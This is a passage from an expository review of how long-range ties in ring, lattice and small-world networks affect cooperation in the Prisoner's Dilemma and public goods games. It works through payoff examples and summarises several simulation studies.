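The same kind of tie can also hurt cooperators. Suppose D1, the defector at the border of one long cluster, has a tie to Z, a cooperator deep inside another. D1 then has three cooperating neighbours, Z and the two nearest cooperators, C1 and C2, so it earns 3b, or 4.2 at b = 1.4. No cooperator earns more than 4, so D1 keeps defecting, and C1, C2 and Z all copy it. Without the tie, D1 would have copied C2, and the cooperators' border would have moved forward.

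The table shows both clusters over ten rounds at b = 1.4. A positive number means the first cluster has gained that many places since the start.

| Round | Border without the tie | Border with the tie | Defectors inside the second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | +2 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | +4 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | +6 | −2 | 3 |
| 7 | +7 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | +8 | 0 | 5 |
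| 9 | +9 | +1 | 3 |
| 10 | +10 | 0 | 5 |

Rounds 5 and 10 are identical, including the single cooperator just beyond D1, so the same five rounds repeat forever. After the first round D1 has nobody left to exploit, and the border recovers. But Z is now a defector among cooperators, so it earns 5.6 and its four neighbours copy it. Each time the border advances far enough to make D1 cooperate, Z earns enough from its neighbours to turn D1 back into a defector. One tie has stopped a border that would otherwise have kept advancing, and has left a permanent pocket of defectors in a cluster that had none.

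The damage occurs only when 3b exceeds 4, so b must be above 4/3. Below that, D1 copies Z instead, and the border advances one extra place. This happens because D1 earns 3 as soon as it converts, so the next two defectors copy it together. When b is between 1.5 and 2, the border would stand still without the tie, but with it the first cluster loses two places and the second loses five, and then both stay as they are.

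At lower b the harm comes later, after two fronts of cooperators have met. At b = 1.2 the meeting leaves a gap of two defectors whom no cooperator copies. If one of them has a tie to a cooperator deep in a distant cluster, that defector earns 4.8, and every cooperator tied to it copies it. The gap then cycles through five, three and one defectors, and so does a new pocket around the distant player. The two places together hold six defectors on average, compared with two on the ring without the tie.

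An extra partner does not explain the harm by itself. If D1 replaces its tie to D3, another defector, with a tie to Z, it still has four neighbours and still earns 4.2. An added tie does less damage in a model that averages payoffs over neighbours instead of adding them up. At b = 1.4, D1's average, multiplied by four for comparison, is 3.36. C1, C2 and Z can all see a cooperator earning 4, so they do not copy D1. D1 still earns more than any cooperator it can see, so it keeps defecting and the border stops moving. Studies that add ties and add up payoffs will therefore tend to find weak ties more harmful at a border than studies that average payoffs.

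In the donation game the tied border defector earns 3b, where b now stands for the benefit, and the most successful cooperators earn 4b − 4c. The clusters therefore shrink if the benefit-to-cost ratio is below 4, where the border could not have advanced even without the tie. Between 4 and 5 the tie stops a border that would otherwise have advanced, and above 5 D1 copies Z. A row of three converted players also needs a ratio above 5 to start growing, because each of them bears the cost c on its long tie as well.

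### Exposing clusters and reconnecting them

In all these examples, a cooperator earns a lot because its neighbours cooperate, and a defector at the far end of a tie can copy the cooperator's strategy but not its neighbours. A defector benefits from a long tie immediately, because it needs only one more cooperator. A single tie therefore helps a defector at the edge of a cluster more than it helps a new cooperator far from any cluster.

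More ties can fix this by giving a converted player the cooperating neighbours it lacks. Ties between clusters also raise cooperators' earnings. At b = 1.7 a border on the ring does not move, because C2 earns 3 and D1 earns 3.4. If C2 has a tie to a cooperator in another cluster, it earns 4 and D1 copies it. The border advances one place and stops again, because the next defector has no neighbour earning 4.

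In *Social games in a social network*, Abramson and Kuperman suggested much the same sequence to explain their simulations of rewired rings. They conjectured that rewiring first scatters the members of a small group of cooperators, who then face more defectors, and that with still more long ties cooperators "may start to reconnect" and hold out. They admitted that this did not explain their result for players with six neighbours, where moderate rewiring slightly reduced defection. The calculations above support both parts of the conjecture for four neighbours.

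Vilone and colleagues report a similar pattern when ties are added to the four-neighbour ring. A few added ties expose cooperators to defectors with higher payoffs. Once the added ties outnumber the local ones, cooperation recovers, which they attribute to hubs whose many neighbours copy them. A player with two long ties, who recruits all four of its neighbours at once, is the smallest example of such a hub.

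Real networks show the same two effects, though less cleanly. In *Mesoscopic structure conditions the emergence of cooperation on social networks*, Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez ran imitate the best on two of them. The first joined 1,133 people who exchanged email at a Spanish university, in communities with many ties between them. Nearly everyone cooperated when b was just above 1, but only about 15 per cent did when b was close to 2. The second joined 10,680 users of an encryption program who had vouched for one another, in communities with few ties between them. Cooperation there hardly changed until b reached 2. Many ties between communities thus went with high cooperation at low temptation and a steep fall at high temptation. But the encryption network's communities also had hubs, and after tests on artificial networks, Lozano and colleagues concluded that hubs do more than scarce ties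 to keep cooperation steady. Ties between communities mattered more for how high cooperation could go.

### Behaviour that needs several contacts

A related problem arises with behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call the spread of such behaviour a complex contagion if a person needs at least two different sources before adopting it, and hearing from the same person twice does not count. Joining a strike or trusting an unproven technology may work this way.

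The spread of a behaviour then depends on the width of the bridge between two neighbourhoods, meaning the number of ties in it. On the ring with four neighbours, overlapping neighbourhoods have a bridge of three ties, and a behaviour that needs two adopters uses all three. Two ties reach the next player, and the third, together with that player, reaches the one after. A shortcut across the ring also needs three ties, two ending on one player and the third on that player's neighbour. Centola and Macy give a general formula of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties for a behaviour that needs *a* adopters, so a behaviour that needs three adopters requires six.

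Cooperation under imitation resembles this, since one long tie achieves almost nothing and several that end close together can start a cluster. But the two processes count different things:

| Long ties end on | A behaviour that needs two adopters | Cooperation, b below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| one player, two ties | that player adopts, and it stops there | grows |
| three players in a row, one tie each | nobody adopts | grows |
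| one player with two ties, its neighbour with one | spreads | grows |

Under a threshold of two, a player with only one adopting contact does not adopt, however high that contact's payoff. Under imitate the best, one cooperator with a high enough payoff is enough to convert a player. Spreading cooperation further is harder, because the new cooperator's own payoff must then be high enough for others to copy it.

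Moving ties instead of adding them has a further drawback. Centola and Macy point out that a behaviour that needs two adopters relies on every tie in the four-neighbour ring, so moving even one breaks its path along the ring. Something similar happens to a border of cooperators. If the tie between C2 and D1 is removed, D1 earns only b, from C1, and both D1 and the next defector copy C1, who earns 2. But these two new cooperators earn only 2 each, because D1 has lost its tie to C2, and the defector beyond them earns 2b. The border stops there at every b above 1, unless the moved tie happens to give D1 another cooperating neighbour.

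Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, dispute the view that long ties are weak at spreading complex contagions. They argue that thresholds are never strict in practice, since studies of real adoption find that many people adopt after one contact. They first prove that if the local ring stays intact, adding random ties speeds up the spread even with strict thresholds. The time it takes falls from proportional to the population size n to roughly n to the power 2/3. They then replace ties to second-nearest neighbours with random ones. Replacing far fewer than √n ties slows the spread, but replacing far more speeds it up, provided that people occasionally adopt after a single contact. In simulations of 1,000 people, a chance of less than 1 per cent per round of adopting this way was enough.

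The argument does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because adopters in that model never change back. An occasional early adoption is therefore permanent, and under a fixed threshold an extra tie can only help adoption spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation and defection both spread along the same ties. A player who cooperates by accident among defectors earns little and will probably copy one of them later. An extra tie can also make cooperators switch to defection, as the tie to D1 shows.

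### Cohesive groups

If a tie can bring in a competing behaviour, a group with few ties to the outside should be safer. Morris (2000) proved a similar result in *Contagion* for coordination games, in which each player wants to match its neighbours. Two players who both choose 0 earn q each, two who both choose 1 earn 1 − q each, and two who choose differently earn nothing. Each player makes the choice that earns the most against its neighbours' last choices, so it picks 1 if at least a share q of them did. Morris asks whether choice 1 can spread from a finite group to an infinite population.

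Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. Suppose a player switches from 0 to 1 only when at least a share q of its neighbours choose 1. If everyone in a group chooses 0 and each member has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours in the group, then less than a share q of any member's neighbours can choose 1, so no member will ever switch, whatever happens outside. Morris proves that only such groups can stop choice 1 from spreading. The largest q at which choice 1 can take over is the smallest p for which every group that leaves out only finitely many players contains an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group. This q is never above 1/2.

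Scarce ties between groups can greatly lower the largest q at which choice 1 spreads. In one of Morris's examples, the population forms a line of groups of m players, with everyone tied to all others in their own group and to one player in each neighbouring group. Two adjacent groups together are m/(m + 1)-cohesive, so choice 1 takes over only if q is at most 1/(m + 1). With groups of four, choice 1 must be attractive enough that a player adopts it when only one neighbour in five has. On the ring with four neighbours, where the player at the end of any block has half its neighbours outside, choice 1 can spread at any q up to 1/2.

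Morris's result does not carry over to clusters of cooperators, although they also do well when most of their neighbours are like them. Players in his game choose the best reply to their neighbours. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns at least as much as cooperating whatever the neighbours do, so a cooperator who chose the best reply would have no incentive to cooperate, even in a perfectly cohesive cluster. Lozano and colleagues note that best-reply rules lead to full defection even when players interact only locally. Cooperators survive under imitation because they look at what their neighbours earn.

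Cohesion also does not predict which clusters survive imitation. On the ring, blocks of three, four and five cooperators are all 1/2-cohesive, since the players at the ends have two of their four neighbours inside the block. Yet at b = 1.2 only the blocks of four and five survive, and at b = 1.7 only the block of five does. The surviving clusters that Segovia-Martin found on random networks are only 1/8-cohesive, because each of the eight outer players has just one cooperating neighbour, the player in the centre. These clusters last because each outer player can see the central player, who earns 8.

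Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, distinguish contagion from imitation by how far influence reaches. In models of contagion, a player's choice depends on its neighbours' states. In imitation it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, whose strategies determine what the neighbours earn, so the "radius of influence" is two. Their analysis also uses weak selection, under which even one tie between two groups can, in principle, lead selection to favour cooperation.

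Morris's reasoning does apply to conditional cooperators, who cooperate when enough of their neighbours do. Spencer (2018), in *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, simulated players who cooperate if at least a share h of their neighbours did so in the previous round. Everyone started out cooperating, then a random set of players had to defect briefly. As long ties replaced local ones, a smaller disturbance was enough to make cooperation collapse. Clustering protected cooperation only above a certain level, which rose with h, and made no difference when h was low. Weak ties are dangerous to these players because they replace neighbours who support one another with neighbours who do not.

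A lack of ties can also leave a population divided. In *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010) found that in coordination games on real social networks, players often failed to settle on one behaviour. They traced this to regions with few or no alternative paths, where ties join players with different numbers of neighbours. Narrow bridges thus preserve the existing behaviour on either side, whether cooperation or defection.

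### When players copy a random neighbour

Most of these results depend on players copying their highest-earning neighbour. The outcome changes if one player at a time picks a random neighbour and copies it only if it earns more. Y, the only defector with a tie to a high-earning cooperator, picks that cooperator one time in five and switches to cooperation. It then earns 1, and four times in five it picks a local defector who earns b and switches back. Y therefore cooperates only a fifth of the time, whereas under imitate-the-best it cooperated permanently. Under the replicator rule, Y cooperates about 62 per cent of the time at b = 1.4. Under either rule, its neighbours never copy its cooperation, because 1 is less than b. The finding that a single tie cannot convert a whole neighbourhood is therefore more general than the finding that Y cooperates permanently.

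The tie at the border is more harmful under random copying. It favours the defectors at any b above 1, whereas under imitate the best it helped the cooperators at b = 1.2. Without the tie, the border moves forward and back equally often when b is below 1.5. With the tie, at b = 1.2, D1 earns 3.6 and only Z earns more, so D1 switches one time in five instead of one in four. C1 still copies D1 if it picks D1, and now C2, who earns 3, does too.

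Vilone and colleagues expect the replicator rule to change only the speed at which cooperators spread along the ring. The incomes at the border support this only when b is small. At b = 1.1, D1 is four times as likely to copy C2 as C1 is to copy D1. At b = 1.4, C1 is four times as likely to copy D1 as D1 is to copy C2.

Adding ties gives mixed results under random copying. Vukov and colleagues added ties to the four-neighbour ring, capped each player at five neighbours and rescaled incomes so that an extra neighbour brought no automatic gain. When noise was very low, defectors then survived at every b above 1, so cooperators could no longer take over. Cooperators survived alongside them only if the added ties exceeded roughly 4 per cent of the original number.

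## What simulations show as weak ties are added

Rewiring a tenth of the ties on a ring of 1,000 players with four neighbours each creates about 200 long ties. Some stop cluster borders from moving, some connect clusters, and a few land close enough together to start new clusters. There are too many effects to add up by hand, so researchers simulate the game on a computer and count the cooperators who remain. Their results differ on whether more long ties increase or reduce cooperation.

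### The dip at moderate rewiring

In 2001, Abramson and Kuperman put 1,000 players on a ring, half of them cooperators at random positions, and rewired it to different degrees. Everyone played the temptation version with all their neighbours, added up the payoffs, and then imitated the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, all at the same time. After each round they reversed the strategy of one randomly chosen player, because otherwise strategies stopped changing. With four neighbours per player and b = 1.2, nearly 40 per cent defected when the rewiring probability was 0.1, against about 20 per cent on networks that were more regular or more random. Each figure is an average over ten runs, each on a new network.

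The reversals hurt cooperators more than defectors. A lone cooperator among defectors disappears in the next round, while a lone defector among cooperators on the regular ring starts a permanent pocket of defectors. Some of the 20 per cent who defect on the regular ring therefore result from the reversals rather than the starting mixture.

Abramson and Kuperman explained the dip by groups of cooperators that first scatter and later reconnect, as in the small cases already worked out. They added that cooperators need larger groups when players have more than four neighbours, because the defectors at the edge have ties that reach further into the group. Counting incomes on the unrewired ring confirms this. At b = 1.2, the smallest block of cooperators that grows has four members when players have four neighbours, five when they have six, and six when they have eight.

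In simulations with more neighbours, however, the effect of rewiring varied with the number of neighbours. With six neighbours at b = 1.2, moderate rewiring slightly reduced defection. With eight it produced a small peak of defectors, and with ten or more the share of defectors changed in only one direction as rewiring increased. Abramson and Kuperman did not explain the six-neighbour result, but noted that at other values of b the six-neighbour networks had the same peak of defectors as the four-neighbour ones.

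A possible reason is that a front with six neighbours can keep moving after losing a tie. With four neighbours, moving one local tie can stop a front at any temptation b above 1. With six, the first defector beyond a long block earns at most 3b from local ties. If one tie near the border is missing, that defector still has a cooperating neighbour who earns at least 4, so it switches to cooperation whenever b is below 4/3. The front therefore passes the gap at b = 1.2 but stops there at b = 1.4. This would fit a dip that appears only at other temptations, although Abramson and Kuperman do not list the values they tried. It is only an indication, because at a rewiring probability of 0.1 the gaps are a few places apart and overlap. It also does not explain the small peak with eight neighbours, where a front should pass a single gap up to b = 1.5.

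In the simulations, the number of players who changed strategy in a given round rose steadily with rewiring, for every degree and temptation value tested. More switching alone therefore cannot explain why defectors peak at intermediate levels of rewiring.

### Speed or final cooperation

*Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks* (Masuda and Aihara, 2003) used larger neighbourhoods and found no dip. Its 3,600 players had eight neighbours each, either on a ring or on a 60 by 60 square lattice. Rewiring left every player with exactly eight ties, so nobody earned more simply by having more partners. At each step, all players simultaneously copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood, with no random reversals.

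The simulations started with 98 per cent cooperators, and the results fell into three ranges of b, the temptation to defect. When b was small, almost everyone went on cooperating however much the network was rewired. When b was large, cooperators died out on every network. When b was between about 1.3 and 2.3, the outcome depended heavily on rewiring, and more rewiring meant fewer cooperators.

These values of b are probably not comparable with those in most of the other studies. Masuda and Aihara report constantly shifting patterns on the unrewired lattice for b between 1.8 and 2.0, the range that follows from Nowak and May's original version of the game, where players also play against themselves. Without self-play, the shifting patterns occur between 1.6 and 1.67.

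At b = 1.7, with half the players cooperating at the start, the unrewired networks ended with the most cooperators but took the longest to get there. Rewiring shortened this time but lowered the final share of cooperators. Although a little rewiring shortens paths while barely reducing clustering, Masuda and Aihara found no amount that gave full speed without lowering the final share. Their best result was a network that quickly reached a share slightly below that of the unrewired one.

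Short paths speed the spread of both cooperation and defection. Rewired networks reached full cooperation sooner at b = 1.1, starting from only 10 per cent cooperators, and full defection sooner at b = 3, starting from 99.5 per cent cooperators. Masuda and Aihara call small worlds "optimal" because they rank reaching many cooperators quickly as the best outcome and reaching them slowly as the second best. The unrewired network is better if judged only by the final share of cooperators.

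The trade-off was stronger on the ring than on the lattice because rewiring changes the ring more. With eight neighbours per node, the clustering coefficient before rewiring is 9/14 (0.64) on the ring and 3/7 (0.43) on the lattice. Full rewiring brings both close to zero. With 3,600 nodes, the average path is about 225 steps on the ring and about 20 on the lattice, compared with about four in a fully rewired network.

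Two checks by Masuda and Aihara support these results. Random starting positions cause an early crash in cooperation, so they also started with a few rows of nine cooperators, 1 per cent of the population, among defectors. Then they made copying partly random, with players more likely to be copied if they had higher payoffs. Both checks gave a similar pattern, though with more randomness b had to be smaller to reach the same level of cooperation.

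### Rings and two-dimensional lattices

Ten years after Kuperman's first study of the question, he and Risau-Gusman tested whether clustering decides how well cooperators do (*The topological issues of cooperation*, 2011). They started from rings and two-dimensional lattices in which each player had four, six or eight neighbours. They then repeatedly swapped the partners of two ties, which kept each player's number of neighbours the same, until the clustering coefficient reached a chosen value.

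Their game differs slightly from the temptation version. A defector earns t from a cooperator, but the cooperator gets 1 − t instead of 0 and so makes a loss. This is the donation game on another scale, with t equal to b/(b − c), where b is now the benefit. Suppose a cooperator has n more cooperating neighbours than the defector next to it, and both have k neighbours in all. The cooperator then earns more if

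t < k/(k − n),

which is the same as a benefit-to-cost ratio above k/n. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the payoffs it starts from give this direction. With four neighbours and a lead of one, the ratio must exceed 4, which is also the point at which the border on the ring begins to advance.

Since n is a whole number, the final share of cooperators changes in steps as t rises. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found that cooperators survived only in the first two steps, where a lead of one or two neighbours is enough, so they took one value of t from each step.

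When half the players started as cooperators, ordered networks always ended with more cooperators than fully random networks. Between those extremes, cooperation often did not rise steadily with clustering, and on networks made from rings it never did. On the ring, a very small amount of rewiring made cooperation drop abruptly. At equal clustering, networks made from lattices had more cooperators than networks made from rings, and the two matched only when clustering was close to zero. The clustering coefficient therefore cannot predict cooperation by itself, even when every player has the same number of neighbours.

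The ring is fragile because a cluster on it can expand only at its two ends, however long it grows. If rewiring 20 of the 2,000 ties on a ring of 1,000 players with four neighbours each leaves a gap every 50 places on average, and a gap can stop a cluster from spreading, then a surviving cluster fills only the stretch between its two nearest gaps. Defectors keep any stretch without a surviving cluster. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman give the same explanation in general terms, and add that heavier rewiring gives clusters new directions to expand.

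On a two-dimensional lattice, a front can withstand this sort of damage. Roca and colleagues rewired 1 per cent of the ties (about 400) on a lattice of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each, again keeping everyone's number of neighbours the same. They tried four update rules on a grid of 1,681 games, averaging 100 runs for each game. The final shares of cooperators were almost identical to those on the unrewired lattice, and the population settled faster. Other amounts of rewiring gave very similar results as long as the network stayed clustered.

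The incomes on a straight border may explain this. In the temptation version, a border defector on this lattice has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. If rewiring replaces one of its ties to a defector with a tie to a cooperator deep inside another cluster, the defector earns 4b. Its distant partner still has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7, so the defector switches as long as b is below 7/4. Straight borders on the lattice advance only when b is below 5/3 anyway, so the tie does not stop them. On the four-neighbour ring, a border defector with such a tie earned 3b against a cooperator's 4 and stopped the border whenever b exceeded 4/3.

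Under imitate the best, the lattice supports a lot of cooperation, and 1 per cent rewiring left it intact. This result is the most informative because, under the other three rules, even the unrewired lattice does little for cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so rewiring had little cooperation to destroy.

Full rewiring makes cooperation collapse at a lower temptation. Segovia-Martin compared a lattice of 10,000 players, each with eight neighbours, with a random network in which everyone also had eight, running imitate the best 1,000 times at each temptation b. On the random network, 92 per cent of players cooperated up to b = 1.1, but only 19 per cent did at 1.45 and about one in a thousand from 1.55 upwards. On the lattice, cooperation stayed high until about 1.55 and was still 43 per cent at 1.6 and 21 per cent at 1.65, then fell to about two players in 10,000 at 1.67. Above that, both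 networks had almost no cooperators, though the random network had slightly more.

One disagreement about networks with four neighbours per player remains unresolved. Roca and colleagues found very similar results on the square lattice and the random network, which both have practically no triangles. But Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found a large difference in the final share of cooperators, which they suggest could come from either the random network's shorter paths or the lattice's four-player loops. Roca and colleagues compared whole maps of games, while Kuperman and Risau-Gusman compared two values of t.

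*Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient* (2015) studies clustering with equations instead of simulations. It concludes that clustering helps whichever strategy is already in the majority, because it reduces the number of ties between cooperators and defectors. Its formula implies that raising the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.5 halves the number of such ties in a network with four neighbours per player. However, it finds that clustering has no effect on the share of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The formula describes a network only by its degree and its clustering, so it gives the same result for a ring and a lattice that have the same values of both.

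### When few players cooperate at the start

The simulations by Kuperman and Risau-Gusman described so far all began with half the players cooperating. When they began with 10 per cent, cooperators sometimes died out, and this happened more often on ordered networks than on random ones. In the runs where cooperators survived, however, ordered networks again ended with more of them.

What happens to the smallest clusters explains most of this. Suppose each player has eight neighbours and t = 1.1, so that a cooperator loses 0.1 to each defecting neighbour. Suppose also that three cooperators on a random network form a chain. The middle one earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If the network is large, the defectors around the chain are probably each tied to only one of the three, and so earn 1.1. The middle player's six other neighbours then all switch to cooperating, which gives a star of nine cooperators.

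On the eight-neighbour lattice the same three cooperators die out. They are so close together that some defector always touches at least two of them and earns 2.2 or more, while no cooperator earns more than 1.4. Here the triangles help the defectors. A cluster of four does better if it forms a square, because each member earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the best-placed defector outside earns 2.2. The square keeps growing wherever it is on the lattice.

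A star on a random network usually stops growing at nine cooperators. Its outer members each have one cooperating neighbour and earn 0.3, so the defectors beyond them have no reason to switch. If two outer members are tied to each other, both earn 1.4 and recruit the rest of their neighbours. A tie between two separate stars has the same effect. Whether a cluster on a random network keeps growing therefore depends on where it is, and long ties between clusters can start the growth.

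Kuperman and Risau-Gusman used this to derive formulas for the chance that cooperation spreads. For 1,000 players with eight neighbours each, 10 per cent of them cooperators, the formulas give the lattice a chance of about 10 per cent of containing at least one square of four cooperators, and a random network a chance of about 55 per cent of ending up mostly cooperative. With half the players cooperating, the lattice is practically certain to contain a square. The lattice formula overestimates the chance that cooperation spreads, because it ignores other cooperators near the square. A defector that touches two members of the square and one outside cooperator earns 3.3, and if there is such a defector on each of two opposite sides, the square disappears.

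Averaged over all runs, including those in which cooperators died out, populations that started with 50 per cent cooperators did better on ordered networks, while those that started with 10 per cent did better on random ones. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman found the same reversal when players randomly copied neighbours with higher payoffs, with a probability that depended on the neighbour's payoff.

Roca and colleagues reported that under imitate the best, starting with one third, one half or two thirds cooperators made no difference on the eight-neighbour lattice. A two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to start growth there. A lattice of 10,000 players should contain about 27 such blocks on average if one third of the players cooperate, but only 0.02 if 10 per cent do. Their finding therefore holds only when the starting population is large enough and cooperative enough to contain a block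 that grows.

In *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks* (Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini), the population ended up in much the same state whether it started with 10, 50 or 90 per cent cooperators. In the Hawk-Dove game, two players who both fight do worse than a player who gives way, so a few doves, the cooperators in this game, can spread among many hawks without a cluster to protect them. A few scattered cooperators have no such advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the starting number matters there.

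### When players copy by chance

Tomassini and colleagues also show that the effect of network structure depends strongly on the update rule. They rewired a lattice of 2,500 players, each with eight neighbours, using probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1, and compared the resulting networks with a fully random one. Under the replicator rule, all these networks had fewer doves than a well-mixed population. When all players simultaneously copied their highest-scoring neighbour, spatial structure increased the number of doves. When players copied neighbours in proportion to payoff, more regular networks had more doves if the prize was small relative to the cost of a fight, and fewer if it was large.

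In *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma among 1,000 players on a ring, each with four neighbours, using the death-birth rule. The players played a donation game with a benefit of 1.8 and a cost of 0.3. The simulation was run 100 times at each of three amounts of rewiring, and each run lasted a million single-player updates, or about 1,000 per player.

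| Rewiring probability | Lowest share of cooperators | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.704 | 0.794 | 0.873 |
| 0.1 | 0.592 | 0.681 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.660 | 0.736 |

Once rescaled, Cameron and Cintrón-Arias's game has the same temptation as Abramson and Kuperman's, 1.2, but a cooperator also loses 0.2 to each defecting neighbour. In both studies the share of cooperators falls from the regular ring to the small world, but it recovers on the random network only in Abramson and Kuperman's. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias tested just three amounts of rewiring, so they could have missed a low point between 0.1 and 1, but none of their rewired networks was as cooperative as the regular ring. Most of the fall had already happened at 0.1, where the network still has nearly three quarters of its original clustering, so the loss of cooperation does not simply follow the loss of triangles.

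None of the 300 runs had reached fixation when the simulation stopped. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias present their results as confirming a rule that selection favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio (here 6) exceeds the average number of neighbours (here 4). That rule concerns the chance that a single cooperator eventually takes over, but their runs started with a random number of cooperators, often hundreds, and measured how many were left.

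Other simulations with probabilistic copying found the opposite. Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues (2024), in *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property*, used the Fermi rule with a noise K of 1, updating one player at a time, on rewired rings of up to a million players. With four or 16 neighbours, rewiring widened the range of temptations at which cooperators and defectors coexisted. A rewiring probability of 0.1 helped cooperators when the temptation was close to 1. More random networks also had a larger region of games in which everyone ended up cooperating, though this region was small and close to b = 1. Cooperators fared worse with 16 neighbours than with four.

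Their rewiring gives some players extra neighbours, and those players earn more because income is summed over all neighbours. That could explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it, since Pereira and colleagues also found more cooperation on a random network where everyone had exactly four neighbours than on a square lattice with four. Much larger differences between players can destabilise cooperation. In *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* (Kim, Trusina and colleagues), a small world with one very influential player had sudden breakdowns of cooperation when others copied that player's defection.

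Vukov and colleagues' results on a noisy ring fit with those of Pereira and colleagues. Adding ties equal to 2 per cent of the original number was enough for cooperators and defectors to coexist at every noise level they studied, including levels at which one strategy always took over the ring without long ties. At 6 and 10 per cent, the two strategies coexisted over a wider range of b. On this ring, a few weak ties let cooperators survive at temptations where they would otherwise have died out, and let defectors survive at some lower temptations where cooperators would otherwise have taken over.

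Cameron and Cintrón-Arias mention a 2005 review in which Hauert and Szabó found that small worlds where everyone has the same number of neighbours support cooperation better than square lattices. A square lattice with four neighbours per node has no triangles, so rewiring it removes less of what protects cooperators than rewiring a ring does.

### Public goods games

In a public goods game, each cooperator in a group contributes 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among everyone in the group, including defectors, who contribute nothing. On a network, each player hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours, so if everyone has four neighbours, each player belongs to five groups of five. A cooperator then gets back r/5 for each 1 it contributes, so defecting earns more when r is below 5.

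Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, ran this game with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start, and an average of four neighbours each. A player picked a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copied it with a probability that grew with the difference in income. They ran 300 simulations for each whole-number value of r from 1 to 5, some of them for millions of rounds. At r = 3, the ring sometimes ended in full defection and sometimes with a large majority of cooperators. A small world with a rewiring probability of 0.05 almost always ended with a handful of cooperators at most. At r = 4 and above, cooperators were a large majority on both networks.

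The threshold is therefore higher on the small world than on the ring, but the size of the difference is uncertain because r changed in steps of 1. Manfredi and colleagues attribute the higher threshold to less compact clusters, which defectors can invade more easily. On the ring, single defectors and adjacent pairs of defectors earned more than any cooperator around them and could not be converted, much like the last gap between two fronts under imitate the best. When players also tended to conform to their neighbours, these defectors disappeared and the ring reached full cooperation at r = 4. Conformity hardly changed the average level of cooperation on the small world.

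Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, calculated exact thresholds for weak selection. For rewired rings of 100 players with four neighbours, they found the r above which a single cooperator has a better than 1/100 chance of taking over. This threshold, averaged over 1,000 networks for each rewiring probability, rose with rewiring. The rise was clear only under the death-birth rule and was slight when players compared themselves with one random neighbour.

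Wang and Su explain this by the distance over which players interact and compete. In a public goods game, a player's income depends on its neighbours' neighbours, who share groups with it. Under death-birth updating, the players competing for a vacant place are also two steps apart. Triangles bring these players closer together, so they help most when both the game and the competition extend two steps. In a two-player game, income comes only from direct neighbours, so this result cannot be carried over to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

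### What raises or lowers cooperation

The table groups the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods results by the condition that seems to change the effect of long ties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma rows, players imitate the best unless the table lists another rule. In the public goods row, each player picks a random neighbour and may copy it only if that neighbour earns more.

| Condition | Long ties lower cooperation | Long ties raise it or make little difference |
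|---|---|---|
| Degree | Four neighbours, b = 1.2: defectors rise from about 20 to nearly 40 per cent at a rewiring of 0.1, then fall back (Abramson and Kuperman) | Six neighbours, b = 1.2: slightly fewer defectors at moderate rewiring (Abramson and Kuperman) |
| Dimension | Ring: an abrupt drop after very little rewiring (Kuperman and Risau-Gusman) | Two-dimensional lattice, eight neighbours: 1 per cent rewiring changes almost nothing (Roca and colleagues) |
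| Temptation | Middle range, eight neighbours: fewer cooperators, reached sooner (Masuda and Aihara) | Low temptation: nearly everyone cooperates, reached sooner (Masuda and Aihara) |
| Update rule | Death-birth on a ring: the median falls from 0.79 to 0.68 and then 0.66 (Cameron and Cintrón-Arias) | Fermi rule with b close to 1: more cooperation on rewired rings (Pereira and colleagues) |
| Starting numbers | Half cooperators: fully random networks end with fewer than ordered ones (Kuperman and Risau-Gusman) | 10 per cent cooperators: they survive more often on random networks (Kuperman and Risau-Gusman) |
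| Public goods game on a ring | r = 3: the ring can sustain cooperation, the small world almost never does (Manfredi and colleagues) | r = 4 or more: a large majority cooperates on both (Manfredi and colleagues) |

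## When cooperation takes over groups joined by few ties

The simulations described so far count the cooperators left after many rounds, usually in a population where half the players cooperated at the start. Other research starts with a single cooperator among defectors and calculates the chance that cooperation takes over the population. Its results for weak ties are different. Cooperation that could never do well in a separate group can do well once a few ties join that group to others, but adding more ties between the groups then hurts cooperation.

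### The chance of a takeover

These calculations use the donation game, with benefit b and cost c. The fixation probability of cooperation is the chance that a single cooperator, placed at random, takes over the population. Selection favours cooperation if this probability is above 1/N, its value when payoffs make no difference. In that neutral case, everyone's strategy eventually descends from one of the N original players, and a player picked at random has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor.

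As a second test, some researchers check whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, show that the two tests give the same result for the donation game under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom.

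Cooperation can pass either test and still be unlikely to take over. In a population of 1,000, selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator takes over 11 times in 10,000 instead of the 10 expected by chance.

### The b/c > k rule

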